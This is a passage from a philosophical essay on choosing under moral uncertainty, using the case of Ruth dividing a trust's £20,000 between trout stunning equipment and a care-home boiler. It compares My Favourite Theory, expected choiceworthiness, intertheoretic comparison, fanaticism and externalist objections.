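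She should therefore repair the boiler and buy the second-hand equipment. If she were also unsure what the equipment would achieve, each score in the table would itself be an expected value, averaged over the possible outcomes.

The compromise isn't best under any of the three hypotheses, so neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option could recommend it. Both would also rule out drug A if Ruth faced a moral version of Jill's case. Yet if the scores are right, the compromise is plainly the sensible choice. Compared with it, the new boiler offers a 40% chance of gaining 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 28, and new stunning equipment offers a 60% chance of gaining 2 and a 40% chance of losing 29. This comparison assumes that a point means the same under every hypothesis, which many philosophers dispute.

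### How many theories Ruth has

My Favourite Theory has another problem, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Suppose that last month Ruth hadn't yet thought about whether death harms a trout. Her only two hypotheses were that trout have no weight (credence 0.40) and that their pain matters (0.60). Under My Favourite Theory, she should have bought the new stunning equipment. Then she reads about the dispute over death and divides the 0.60 into 0.35 and 0.25. Under the same rule, she should now buy the boiler instead, even though she has learned nothing about boilers or pain and the distinction she has drawn makes no difference to any of her options.

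MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of theory-individuation. The other two rules avoid it. If Ruth divides the hypothesis, new stunning equipment is still the option most likely to be best, and the compromise still has an expected choiceworthiness of 8.4.

A defender of My Favourite Theory therefore needs a principled way to count theories. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) proposes treating two theories as versions of the same one only if a person is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. The trust might one day vote on closing the farm, so by this test Ruth has three theories and should buy the boiler.

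This gives a definite answer, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she spreads her remaining credence over 98 slightly different versions, with 0.01 in each. She has to choose between a larger total benefit that is unequally distributed and a slightly smaller one that is equally distributed. The equal distribution is better according to all 98 versions. Under My Favourite Theory, she should still choose the unequal one, because utilitarianism has more of her credence than any single version of prioritarianism.

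Gustafsson replies that anyone who objects to this must be assuming one of two things. The critic might think Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which has its own difficulties. Or the critic might think the 98 versions should be grouped together, in which case there is a better way to count theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. Gustafsson also considers the more modest idea that a theory with a tiny credence shouldn't decide what someone does, but he thinks this is only a weaker form of My Favourite Option.

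The reply does not answer a critic who would rather average across the views. If Tracy can compare what is at stake on each view, expected choiceworthiness weights all 98 versions properly, and nobody has to decide whether they are one theory or many. The problem is especially bad for someone guessing about an observer, because observers can differ by degrees. One might value preventing the trout's pain at £1.50, another at £1.60, and so on, so Ruth's favourite hypothesis could easily have a credence below 0.01.

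My Favourite Option has a similar problem because its recommendation depends on how we count options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose the farm could buy either of two kinds of new stunning equipment. One fails slightly less often, while the other lets staff return a few undersized fish to the water alive. The observer will slightly prefer the more reliable equipment if it minds pain but not death, and the other if it minds both. The reliable equipment now has a 0.35 chance of being best and the other has 0.25, so the boiler, with 0.40, becomes the option most likely to be best. Ruth would then buy the boiler because she had two kinds of stunning equipment to choose from instead of one.

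My Favourite Option can also lead a person to keep switching between the same options. If Ruth has equal credence in three moral views, which rank working in the library, nursing and running the orchard as her three advisors did, her probabilities form the same cycle as the advisors' votes. Comparing the careers two at a time, she would always have a reason to switch. If she paid a £100 fee for each change, she could end up back in her original job, £300 poorer.

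### A defence and a retraction

Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory partly because it avoids such circles. They argued that it prescribes consistent choices over time and never requires comparing how much is at stake on different theories. They said its main rivals either lead people through a series of choices to an option morally worse than the one they started with, or need a non-arbitrary way to make those comparisons. If a critic complains that Ruth would be risking 28 points to gain 1, they can reply that the points belong to different theories and that nobody has explained what it means to compare them.

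Gustafsson and Torpman also had to repair the rule for cases where a person has no single favourite theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who is evenly divided between a view that permits abortion and a radical view that opposes it. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday because the radical view permits it, then punish himself on Thursday because the other view permits that. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore added that, when theories tie, he may not follow the one he has violated most recently. They also added that a person whose favourite theory permits every option should consult her next favourite. Otherwise she might choose an option that another theory condemns when she could have chosen one that both permit. These repairs work, but they make the rule much more complicated.

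Gustafsson withdrew his support for the rule in 2022, after finding that it could lead to bad plans even if nobody can compare stakes across theories. We can adapt his argument to the trust's £20,000.

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.5 that trout have no moral weight and 0.5 that their pain matters. Before she spends the money, a friend is going to send her an article. She knows that it makes a strong argument for one of these views, but not which one, and she expects it to raise her credence in that view to 0.6. Under My Favourite Theory, she will buy the boiler if the article supports the first view and new stunning equipment if it supports the second.

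If trout in fact have no weight, there is a 0.6 chance that the article will favour that view. This follows from Ruth's own credences, because she thinks each kind of article equally likely and would be 60% confident in whichever view it supported. The expected choiceworthiness of her plan, assuming that trout have no weight, is therefore:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

The compromise would have scored 9. If the trout's pain does matter, the article has a 0.6 chance of supporting that view, so her plan again has an expected choiceworthiness of −2, while the compromise would have scored 8.

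Before the article arrives, Ruth can work out that she is following a worse plan whichever view is correct. Each calculation assumes a single view, so she never has to compare a point on one view with a point on the other. She therefore can't defend the plan by saying that the stakes are incomparable. Gustafsson shows that the same problem affects My Favourite Option and several methods that try to put theories on a common scale without comparing their stakes directly.

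Ruth could avoid the bad plan by deciding on Monday what to buy and sticking to that decision whatever she reads in the article. Gustafsson thinks this is a poor solution. A conscientious person doesn't ignore moral evidence, and it is hard to see why she should follow Monday's decision rather than her better-informed judgement on Friday.

If Ruth maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would choose the compromise whichever article arrived. Gustafsson proves more generally that a person who follows this rule will never adopt a plan that is worse on every view she takes seriously, provided she keeps the same exchange rates between the views. He still suspects that any exchange rates will be arbitrary, but concludes that the rule might be the best approach available. He also leaves open that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, but acknowledges that this wouldn't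 help a morally uncertain person, since she still wouldn't know which theory to be certain of.

### The case for averaging

Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have all defended versions of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They argue, in part, that stakes should matter. Suppose someone is 51% sure that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% sure that it is a moral atrocity. Doing it would be reckless, but someone who considered only which view is more likely would have no reason to refrain.

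MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should treat moral uncertainty as we treat other kinds. We already use expected value when we are uncertain about medicine, the weather or train tickets, and we don't use one rule for biology and another for physics. It would be odd if moral uncertainty alone required a different rule.

It seems reasonable to assign probabilities to moral claims even if any moral truths hold necessarily, because we can do the same in mathematics, where truths also hold necessarily. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. She is using expected value to handle her uncertainty about a necessary truth, and she seems to be doing so correctly.

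Their most persuasive example is Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, in the moral sense, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is an empirical question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide. Ruth's case is similar. Her credence is 0.8 that trout feel pain and 0.5 that their pain gives her a reason to pay more. When she chooses a fish, the average depends only on the product of the two credences, so swapping them wouldn't change it.

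This argument supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't show that averaging is right for either. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) makes the conditional claim that if it is rational to maximise expected utility when we are unsure of the facts, it is rational to maximise expected choiceworthiness when we are unsure of morality. Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues say that if she is right about empirical uncertainty, we should give the same extra weight to bad moral possibilities. In the trust's case, that would strengthen the argument for the compromise, whose worst score is 8.

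Another objection is that averaging asks too much of people. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give a large part of their income to those in extreme poverty. Even readers who reject his argument should probably give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving the money is at least permissible, so caution seems to favour giving it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the objection counts the sacrifice twice, because people already considered its size when deciding how plausible Singer's view is. This is a fair reply, but someone who has done this may still be surprised by how much she has to give up for a view she mostly rejects.

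Sepielli offers a different reason to care about these probabilities. A person who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only make her best try at it. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) understands what is right for an uncertain person as her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. This helps clarify what it means to act on a best guess. Jill's best guess at the cure is a toss-up between B and C, but her best try at doing well by John is to prescribe drug A.

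A best try should also respond to how probable a moral claim is, which isn't always how probable the person takes it to be. Sepielli discusses a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he has begun to suspect that driving is incompatible with the proper role of women. If what he ought to do depended on his own credences, his refusal might be right in some sense. Sepielli avoids this by appealing to what he calls epistemic probabilities, the ones people state when they say that there is a slight chance of something. He thinks the probability that women have such a role is about zero, whatever the father believes. But Sepielli is expressing his own credence when he says this, and the father would state a different probability just as sincerely. The distinction is still useful to Ruth, because she can use it to focus on the arguments about fish rather than on how strongly she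 feels.

(Some philosophers deny that a person's moral uncertainty should affect what she ought to do at all, however she arrives at her probabilities.)

At the fishmonger's, the choice of rule can matter even though Ruth has only two options and two possible verdicts. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both tell her to buy the stunned trout, because her credence is 0.6 that the observer would think it worth the extra £2. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she also has to guess how much the observer would mind the pain. Suppose it would value preventing the pain at £12 if it minds, and at nothing if it doesn't. Paying £2 then gains her £10 worth of value or loses her £2, and the average is:

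0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £2 = £5.20

She should buy the stunned trout even if her credence that the observer minds the pain falls to 0.2, when the observer would probably favour saving her money. But if an observer who minds the pain would value preventing it at only £3, then at a credence of 0.6 the average value of spending the extra £2 is 0.6 × £1 − 0.4 × £2 = −£0.20. She should then buy the cheaper fish, although the observer would probably have bought the stunned one.

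## Comparing the stakes when guesses disagree

When Ruth bought her fish, she could weigh the observer's possible verdicts in pounds. Deciding how to spend the village trust's £20,000 is harder, because averaging the scores in her table means adding points from one hypothesis about the observer to points from another. The compromise of repairing the boiler and buying second-hand stunning equipment came out best on the assumption that a point means the same under all three hypotheses, and nothing obvious guarantees that it does. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, which Hedden and Gracely think nobody can solve.

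### Why a point has no fixed size

Within a single view, we can measure differences in value with gambles. Suppose an observer ranks the new stunning equipment first, the compromise second and the new boiler last, and thinks the compromise is exactly as good as a gamble with a 14/15 chance of the equipment and a 1/15 chance of the boiler. The compromise is then 14/15 of the way from worst to best. Ruth's scores of −20 for the boiler, 8 for the compromise and 10 for the equipment fit this, but so would 0, 280 and 300, because the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

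Moving the zero on one hypothesis's scale doesn't change which option has the highest average, because adding 20 to every score under that hypothesis raises all three averages equally. Changing the size of a point can change the result, and we can't use the observers' rankings of gambles to compare the size of a point across hypotheses, because each observer ranks gambles only by its own standards.

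Even views as similar as utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which favours the worse off, can be hard to put on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues show that we can't fix an exchange rate by assuming that both views agree about the value of saving a life, because the rate depends on whose life is saved. If we save a girl of 16 who then lives to 25, a utilitarian counts 9 years gained. A prioritarian who takes the square root of the years lived counts 5 − 4 = 1, so one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian ones. If we save a woman of 64 who then lives to 73, the utilitarian still counts 9, but the prioritarian counts about 0.54, so one prioritarian point is worth about 17 utilitarian ones.

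### How wrong the scale can be

Ruth can find out how much the scale matters before she tries to fix it. She multiplies every score under the first hypothesis, that trout have no weight, by a number k. If k is 2, a point under that hypothesis is worth two points under the others. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then:

New boiler: 4k − 12

New stunning equipment: 6 − 8k

Repair and second-hand equipment: 3.6k + 4.8

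| k | New boiler | New stunning equipment | Compromise | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −11.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | New stunning equipment |
| 1 | −8 | −2 | 8.4 | Compromise |
| 10 | 28 | −74 | 40.8 | Compromise |
| 50 | 188 | −394 | 184.8 | New boiler |

The compromise is best whenever k is between about 0.10 and 42. Ruth could therefore be wrong about the scale by a factor of nine in one direction or forty in the other and still choose correctly.

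She would have much less room for error if the second-hand equipment were sold before she could buy it. She would then have to choose between the new boiler and the new stunning equipment. The better option changes at k = 1.5, and she would need a fairly precise exchange rate to be confident in either choice.

Other choices are even safer than the compromise. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter but isn't sure. The risotto is better if it does matter and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order it however the two views are scaled against each other. MacAskill also gives a version of Susan's case with one human patient and two chimpanzees. Splitting the drug leaves the human at 99% of full health and each chimpanzee at 50%. If we multiply the scores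 on the view that chimpanzees don't matter by k, splitting the drug is best for any k from about 0.01 to 199.

Compromises tend to remain good choices when the scale changes because they are close to the best option on every view. So it makes sense for Ruth to look for a good compromise before an exchange rate.

### What the views have in common

One way to find an exchange rate is to look for something that both views value equally. Suppose two utilitarians agree about everything except whether animals count. It seems that a human life has the same value on both views, and that the view that counts animals just adds their value. Ruth likewise assumed in her sum at the fishmonger's that an observer who minded the trout's pain and one who didn't would value her £2 equally.

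The care home's residents could serve the same purpose in the trust's decision if all three kinds of observer care about them equally. Surprisingly, this assumption implies that k is small. On the second hypothesis, the new stunning equipment beats the compromise by 2 points, even though it leaves the residents with a failing boiler and the second-hand equipment is nearly as good for the trout. An observer with those priorities must think far more is at stake for the trout than for the residents.

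Suppose the good of the residents and the good of the trout add up, and second-hand equipment gives the trout 90% of the benefit of new equipment. The residents gain 29k points if Ruth chooses the compromise over the new stunning equipment, so the trout must lose 29k + 2. That loss is a tenth of the 30k + 30 points the trout gain if she buys the new stunning equipment instead of the new boiler. So k is about 0.04, and Ruth should buy the new stunning equipment. She might reasonably revise her scores instead, since she made them up without checking whether she had given the residents the same weight throughout.

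Common ground between views can also let one dominate another. Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who values a unit of each equally. She can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she should do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters, a result Hedden thinks is crazy.

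MacAskill and colleagues reply that we don't reason this way about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Even a small chance of this would have dominated the decision, but nobody would infer that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seems. The reply has some force, but everyone agreed about how bad igniting the atmosphere would be, whereas the enormous stakes in Hedden's case come from the choice of unit.

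A more basic limitation is that many views have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common ground offers no obvious way to compare a utilitarian view with a Kantian one.

### A single scale of choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues propose that choiceworthiness is a quantity, like mass. Two physicists with different theories can mean the same thing by "mass", so it makes sense to say that one assigns an object twice the mass that the other does. If choiceworthiness works the same way, every moral view assigns amounts of the same thing, and we can ask whether one view assigns an act twice as much of it as another view does.

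Their main argument concerns Sophie, who has always thought that her family and friends matter more than strangers, and who comes to think that everybody matters equally. She might have decided that her family matters only as much as she used to think strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she had always thought her family did. Both views rank all her options the same way, but on the second there is more at stake whenever she helps or harms anyone. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed if she came to hold the first view, and newly connected to strangers if she came to hold the second. If these really are two different views, there must be more to a moral view than how it ranks options.

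The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether rival views share a scale, and asks what evidence could favour one of two views that agree about every choice. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on why Sophie changed her mind. She should lean towards the first view if she wanted a simpler theory, and towards the second if it struck her as arbitrary whom she was related to. This is plausible for someone revising her own opinion, but less helpful for comparing views without such a shared history.

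Ruth could spread her credence over several exchange rates, but her choice could then depend on which hypothesis's points she uses as the unit. Suppose she thinks that a point under the first hypothesis is equally likely to be worth ten points under the others or a tenth of a point. The average is 5.05, so given a choice between the new boiler and the new stunning equipment, she should buy the boiler. She could also express the same doubt by saying that a point under the other hypotheses is equally likely to be worth a tenth of a point under the first or ten points. That average is also 5.05, but now she should buy the stunning equipment.

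A defender of the single scale can say that the first calculation is right if Ruth is unsure how much is at stake for the residents, and the second is right if she is unsure how much is at stake for the trout. That seems correct, but to choose between them she has to know which of these she is unsure about. In this case, the compromise is best on both calculations.

### Giving each view an equal say

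If there is no fact about how two views compare, we might still want a fair way to combine them. Ted Lockhart proposed that we treat the best available option as equally good on every view, and the worst as equally bad. Under each of Ruth's hypotheses, the best and worst options are 30 points apart, so k would be 1.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that divide options into two sharply separated groups. Suppose a woman gives 1% credence to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a utilitarian view on which the worst possible act is to force 10 billion people to live in agony. If we apply Lockhart's method to all possible options, a lie on the first view is as bad as 10 billion lives of agony on the second. Under this method, she therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the first view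 were 0.000001%.

They prefer to equalise the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They argue that a view on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures this distance. For Ruth's three options, it is about 13.9 under the first hypothesis and 13.7 under each of the others. Setting k at about 0.98 makes the standard deviations equal, and the compromise is then the best option.

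However, the answer depends on which options we include. Suppose the second-hand equipment is no longer available and Ruth must choose between the new boiler and the new stunning equipment. The variances are already equal, so k is 1 and she should buy the stunning equipment. Then a company with an appalling record offers to buy the farm. The sale would score 0 under the first hypothesis and −200 under the others, and nobody on the trust would consider it. But including it spreads out the scores under the second and third hypotheses so much that k rises to about 7.4, and Ruth should now buy the boiler.

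MacAskill and colleagues accept that a method based only on the available options can make a choice depend on options that nobody takes, but they still tentatively prefer it. The alternative is to equalise variance over all possible options, which are infinite in number, so we would need a measure, a rule for how much each kind of option counts. Ruth would have to decide what share of all possible options involve fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there is any principled way to choose a measure. Equal variance therefore seems best as a last resort when the views have nothing in common, which is roughly how MacAskill and colleagues use it.

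### Whether one observer means one scale

Ruth may seem able to avoid these problems because she is guessing about a single observer, with a single scale of concern. If the observer minds a trout's painful death a tenth as much as a resident's night without heating, she can use that ratio to weigh one against the other.

But Ruth doesn't know which mind the observer has. Her three hypotheses describe three different minds, so she has to compare the strength of their reactions, as she did with her three advisors. Economists face the same problem when they try to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

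People do make such comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of James, who thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong, and Jane, who thinks it is an abomination. A sceptic could say that we are only comparing where each of them ranks it among other wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues answer that comparing ranks alone couldn't explain why it seems sensible to consider the stakes when we are morally uncertain.

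Strength of feeling can still mislead. An excitable observer might react twice as strongly as a placid one to everything, but that wouldn't make everything matter twice as much. Sepielli once suggested comparing views by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone if each view were true. MacAskill and colleagues object that the strength of that disposition might depend on whether the person is forgiving by temperament, or on whether one of the views would depress her.

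Firth's definition partly helps with this. His observer is dispassionate and otherwise normal, so Ruth can assume that it would react to a familiar harm, such as a night without heating, about as strongly as a calm and well-informed person would. She can then ask how its reaction to the trout would compare. This gives her hypotheses some basis for comparison, which is enough if she is unsure only about how such a mind would react to fish, but not if she is also unsure whether the right observer is Firth's, Campbell's or one that treats certain acts as simply forbidden. And if the observer only reveals value, the strength of its reaction may not match how much is at stake.

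### Views that rank without measuring

Someone may be sure that murder is worse than lying, and lying worse than neglecting a friend, but think it makes no sense to ask how many times worse. MacAskill calls such views merely ordinal. They rank options but give no distances between them, so Ruth has no scores to average.

MacAskill and colleagues treat such views like voters, with each view's credence as the size of its vote. They recommend the Borda Rule, which gives an option points according to how many others it beats. They favour it partly because, unlike some other voting methods, it won't lead a person who becomes more confident in a view to choose an option that is worse according to that view.

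Suppose Ruth's hypotheses only rank the options. The first puts the boiler above the compromise and the compromise above the new stunning equipment, and the other two reverse this order. With two points for first place and one for second, the boiler gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, the new stunning equipment gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the compromise gets 1, so Ruth should buy the new stunning equipment. The compromise loses because this scoring rule doesn't measure how close an option comes to being best on each view. That is a good reason not to use the rule when we have better information.

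The Borda Rule's result also depends on how many options there are. If the heating engineer also offers two slightly worse boilers, the original boiler gains points by beating them on every hypothesis. It now scores 2.8, the new stunning equipment scores 2.4 and the compromise scores 2.2, so under this rule Ruth should buy the boiler. To prevent this, we could make near-identical options share a single weight, but we would then need a measure over options, as we do for equal variance.

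A person may have some credence in moral views that give each option a measurable degree of choiceworthiness and some in views that only rank the options. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest giving the ranking views' Borda scores the same variance as the measured scores, then averaging them all. This makes the calculation possible, although they stress that the Borda scores don't represent how choiceworthy the options are.

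### A pamphlet and a million points

Suppose someone hands Ruth a pamphlet which argues that it is monstrous to divide money between people and animals. She thinks this is nonsense, but gives a credence of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the observer would agree. On this hypothesis, the compromise scores −1,000,000 and the other options score 0. Her other credences shrink slightly to make room, so the expected choiceworthiness of the compromise is:

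0.999 × 8.4 + 0.001 × (−1,000,000) ≈ −992

The new stunning equipment still scores about −2 and the boiler about −8, so Ruth should buy the stunning equipment because of a pamphlet she is almost certain is wrong. A credence of one in 90,000 would have had the same effect, and the author could have offset an even lower credence by claiming higher stakes.

This is fanaticism, where a tiny probability of an enormous value or wrong decides a choice. Infinite stakes make it worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a small credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. However small this credence is, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. Doug should also give some credence to a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Then the expected choiceworthiness of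 not lying is minus infinity too, so the rule gives him no basis for choosing between the two.

Jacob Ross suggested that it may be irrational to give such views any appreciable credence. But a credence of 0 normally means that no evidence could change one's mind, which is an awkward position for a sceptic.

One standard remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. If Ruth ignored anything below 0.01, she could disregard the pamphlet. But any threshold seems arbitrary, and the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. She could split a hypothesis with a credence of 0.02 into four versions, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. Small risks also add up. If someone takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing a person each day, the chance that they kill someone within a thousand days is about 63%. This objection is weaker against ignoring a single moral view. If Ruth ignores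 the pamphlet in a thousand decisions, the chance that it is right is still one in a thousand, though if it is right, she will have gone wrong many times.

The other remedy is to limit how good or bad anything can be. If no score could be lower than −100, the pamphlet would lower the compromise's score by only 0.1 points. A limit makes more sense for money than for lives. A person's second million does less for her than her first, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, saving a third person doesn't seem to matter less because you have already saved two. A limit on the value of saving lives also leads to extreme caution. For some number of lives, we should prefer a given chance of saving that many to a very slightly smaller chance of saving any larger number.

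There is also a serious argument for fanaticism. Suppose a charity can either give a benefit to one person picked at random from a million or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way but would gain more under the second plan if they did, so it seems better for everyone. Choosing it means giving up a certain good for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous one, and the argument works just as well with a trillion people. However, people who accept fanaticism must prefer some gambles to every outcome those gambles could have, and will sometimes give something up to avoid information.

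MacAskill and colleagues don't think anyone has a wholly satisfactory solution to fanaticism. They point out that it also arises under ordinary uncertainty, since nobody can be certain that churchgoers won't enter an infinitely good heaven. They are right that this makes fanaticism a poor reason to single out moral uncertainty, but Ruth still has to decide what to do about the pamphlet.

Her best reply is to ask where the −1,000,000 came from. The number means nothing until someone says how the pamphlet's scale compares with hers. If there is no basis for comparing them, giving the views equal variance would reduce the number to about −29, which lowers the compromise's score by only 0.03 points. This reply won't work against every extreme view. Suppose a view gives the residents their usual weight and also gives a little weight to each of several trillion insects. That view shares a scale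 with Ruth's other hypotheses, and the stakes on that scale could really be enormous.

### If the observer values nothing

Henson feared that Firth's observer might not care whether people were happy. An observer who cared about nothing would give every option a score of 0. If Ruth had a credence of 0.3 in this hypothesis, she would multiply her other credences by 0.7. The compromise would then score about 5.9, the new stunning equipment −1.4 and the boiler −5.6. The order is the same as before, and it would be the same if her credence were 0.99. Because the hypothesis adds 0 to every score, she can act as if it were false even if she thinks it is probably true.

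But nihilism, the view that nothing is valuable, could instead mean that options have no choiceworthiness at all, not even 0, just as a pupil who never sat an exam has no mark. If one term in Ruth's sum is missing, the whole sum may be undefined. MacAskill argued in 2013 that nihilism could be infectious in this way, so that even a tiny credence in it would undermine the expected choiceworthiness of every option.

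MacAskill and colleagues apply the argument to views on which options are incomparable. Suppose a woman can either save a hundred lives or cure another person's headache. She is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which nobody's welfare can be compared with anyone else's. That view ranks neither option above the other, so any scores for the two are consistent with it. If we give curing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives one point, curing the headache has the higher weighted average across the two views. With other scores, saving the lives does. If an option is better only when its average is higher whichever scores we use, saving a hundred lives isn't better than curing a headache.

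They respond by giving each possible set of scores the same variance as the utilitarian ones. A view with a credence of 0.01% then can't outweigh one with 99.99%, and she should save the lives. If Ruth treated nihilism in the same way, the compromise would be best on every set of scores only if her credence in nihilism was below about 0.24. That would be strange, because nothing counts against anything if nihilism is true, yet the scores made up for it would count against the compromise. It seems more sensible to leave nihilism out of the sum. That rule doesn't follow from averaging, but Ruth loses nothing by adopting it if nihilism is true.

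## The case against letting moral uncertainty guide action

All these ways of handling Ruth's credences assume that her moral uncertainty should affect what she does. Externalists deny this. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her moral beliefs. On their view, the true principles apply to her even if she rejects them and has no evidence for them.

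Externalists still think that factual uncertainty matters. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and she has studied the arguments about meat and is nearly certain that eating steak is permissible. Suppose the bottle does contain sweetener and steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla still acts very wrongly if she uses the sweetener, because she risks killing people, whereas Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak.

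On this view, what Ruth ought to do depends on her credence of 0.8 that trout feel pain, but not on her credence of 0.5 that their pain gives her a reason to pay more. If preventing a trout's pain is in fact worth £12, buying the stunned fish has an expected benefit of 0.8 × £12 = £9.60, and she should pay the extra £2. If it is worth nothing, she should buy the cheaper fish. She doesn't know which is true, but externalists don't think that changes what she ought to do.

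Externalism is most attractive when someone's moral views are terrible. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes Bernard, an American slaveholder in the early 1800s. He is 90% sure that he is morally required to beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, but some abolitionist speeches have left him 10% sure that it is deeply wrong. Someone who favors hedging against moral uncertainty would tell him to stop because of that 10%. Harman thinks he should stop because he knows that he is beating captive people, a reason he would have even if he had never heard the speeches.

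Weatherson also attacks a simple principle of caution, that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when you have an alternative that is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle and is 99% sure that eating steak is permissible. She can then work out that eating it is wrong, so she can't coherently remain 99% sure that it's permissible. This refutes the simple principle, but someone who averages can avoid the problem by distinguishing senses of "ought". Martha can be 99% sure that eating steak is permissible given all the facts and moral truths, and still wonder whether it is sensible given her doubts.

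### Whether moral caution is a fetish

Michael Smith, who defended the advisor model of reasons, wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. He thought it a fetish to care only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson uses this idea against moral caution. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who gives something up only because it might be wrong is motivated by a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be.
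2. Good people care about other people, honesty and so on, and the desire to avoid wrongdoing as such is a fetish by comparison.
3. Morality doesn't require anyone to act from a fetish.
4. So morality doesn't require anyone to give something up only because it might be wrong.

If Martha orders tofu because she feels sorry for cows, she is responding to the cows, but if she feels nothing for them and just wants to avoid being guilty of wrongdoing, her motive seems rather self-absorbed.

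Hedden objects only to moral hedging, which means choosing an option to reduce the expected wrongness of one's act. He sees nothing wrong with thinking harder about a moral question, especially one about fairness or respect, or with motives that change as one's moral beliefs do.

Sepielli distinguishes his aim from his motive. He tries to act insofar as there are reasons to, but the fact that there are reasons isn't what motivates him. For example, a man might visit his grandmother because he is fond of her, and still wonder whether he owes her one visit a week or two. If he decides on two, he still goes because he is fond of her, and what he thinks he owes her only affects how often he goes. In the same way, Martha could be moved by what happens to cows and use her credences to decide how much to give up for them, so premise 1 is false of her.

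This doesn't help someone who feels nothing for cows and orders the tofu purely out of caution. But pure caution isn't obviously a vice. Suppose Bernard stopped the beatings only because he was afraid of doing something terrible. We would prefer him to stop out of concern for his victims, but we would hardly criticise him for being afraid.

Ruth can aim at whatever an imaginary observer would value and still care about the trout. She may seem more vulnerable to the objection than Martha because buying the stunned trout to win the observer's approval would be a very strange motive. But a father who follows a paediatrician's advice about his daughter's ear infection usually does so because he cares about his daughter, not to please the paediatrician. Ruth can use the observer in the same way, to help her judge how much the trout's pain matters. Firth's observer reacts to the pain itself, so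 she has to think about the fish to guess the observer's reaction.

This is true even if the pain is bad because of the observer's reaction. Someone who wants red curtains needn't care how they look to normal observers in daylight, even if that is what makes them red. Ruth would have the motive Weatherson attacks only if she lost interest in the trout and cared solely about matching the observer's verdict.

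### Whether false moral beliefs excuse wrongdoing

Harman's main argument is about blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. We don't blame her, because given what she believed, she did what she ought to have done. Harman argues that if moral beliefs worked in the same way, they would excuse too much:

1. If a person's moral beliefs determine what she ought to do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to do what it requires.
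2. Nobody deserves blame for doing what she ought to do given her beliefs.
3. So if moral beliefs determine what people ought to do, nobody who acts on a false moral view she is certain of deserves blame.
4. Some of these people do deserve blame.
5. So moral beliefs don't determine what people ought to do.

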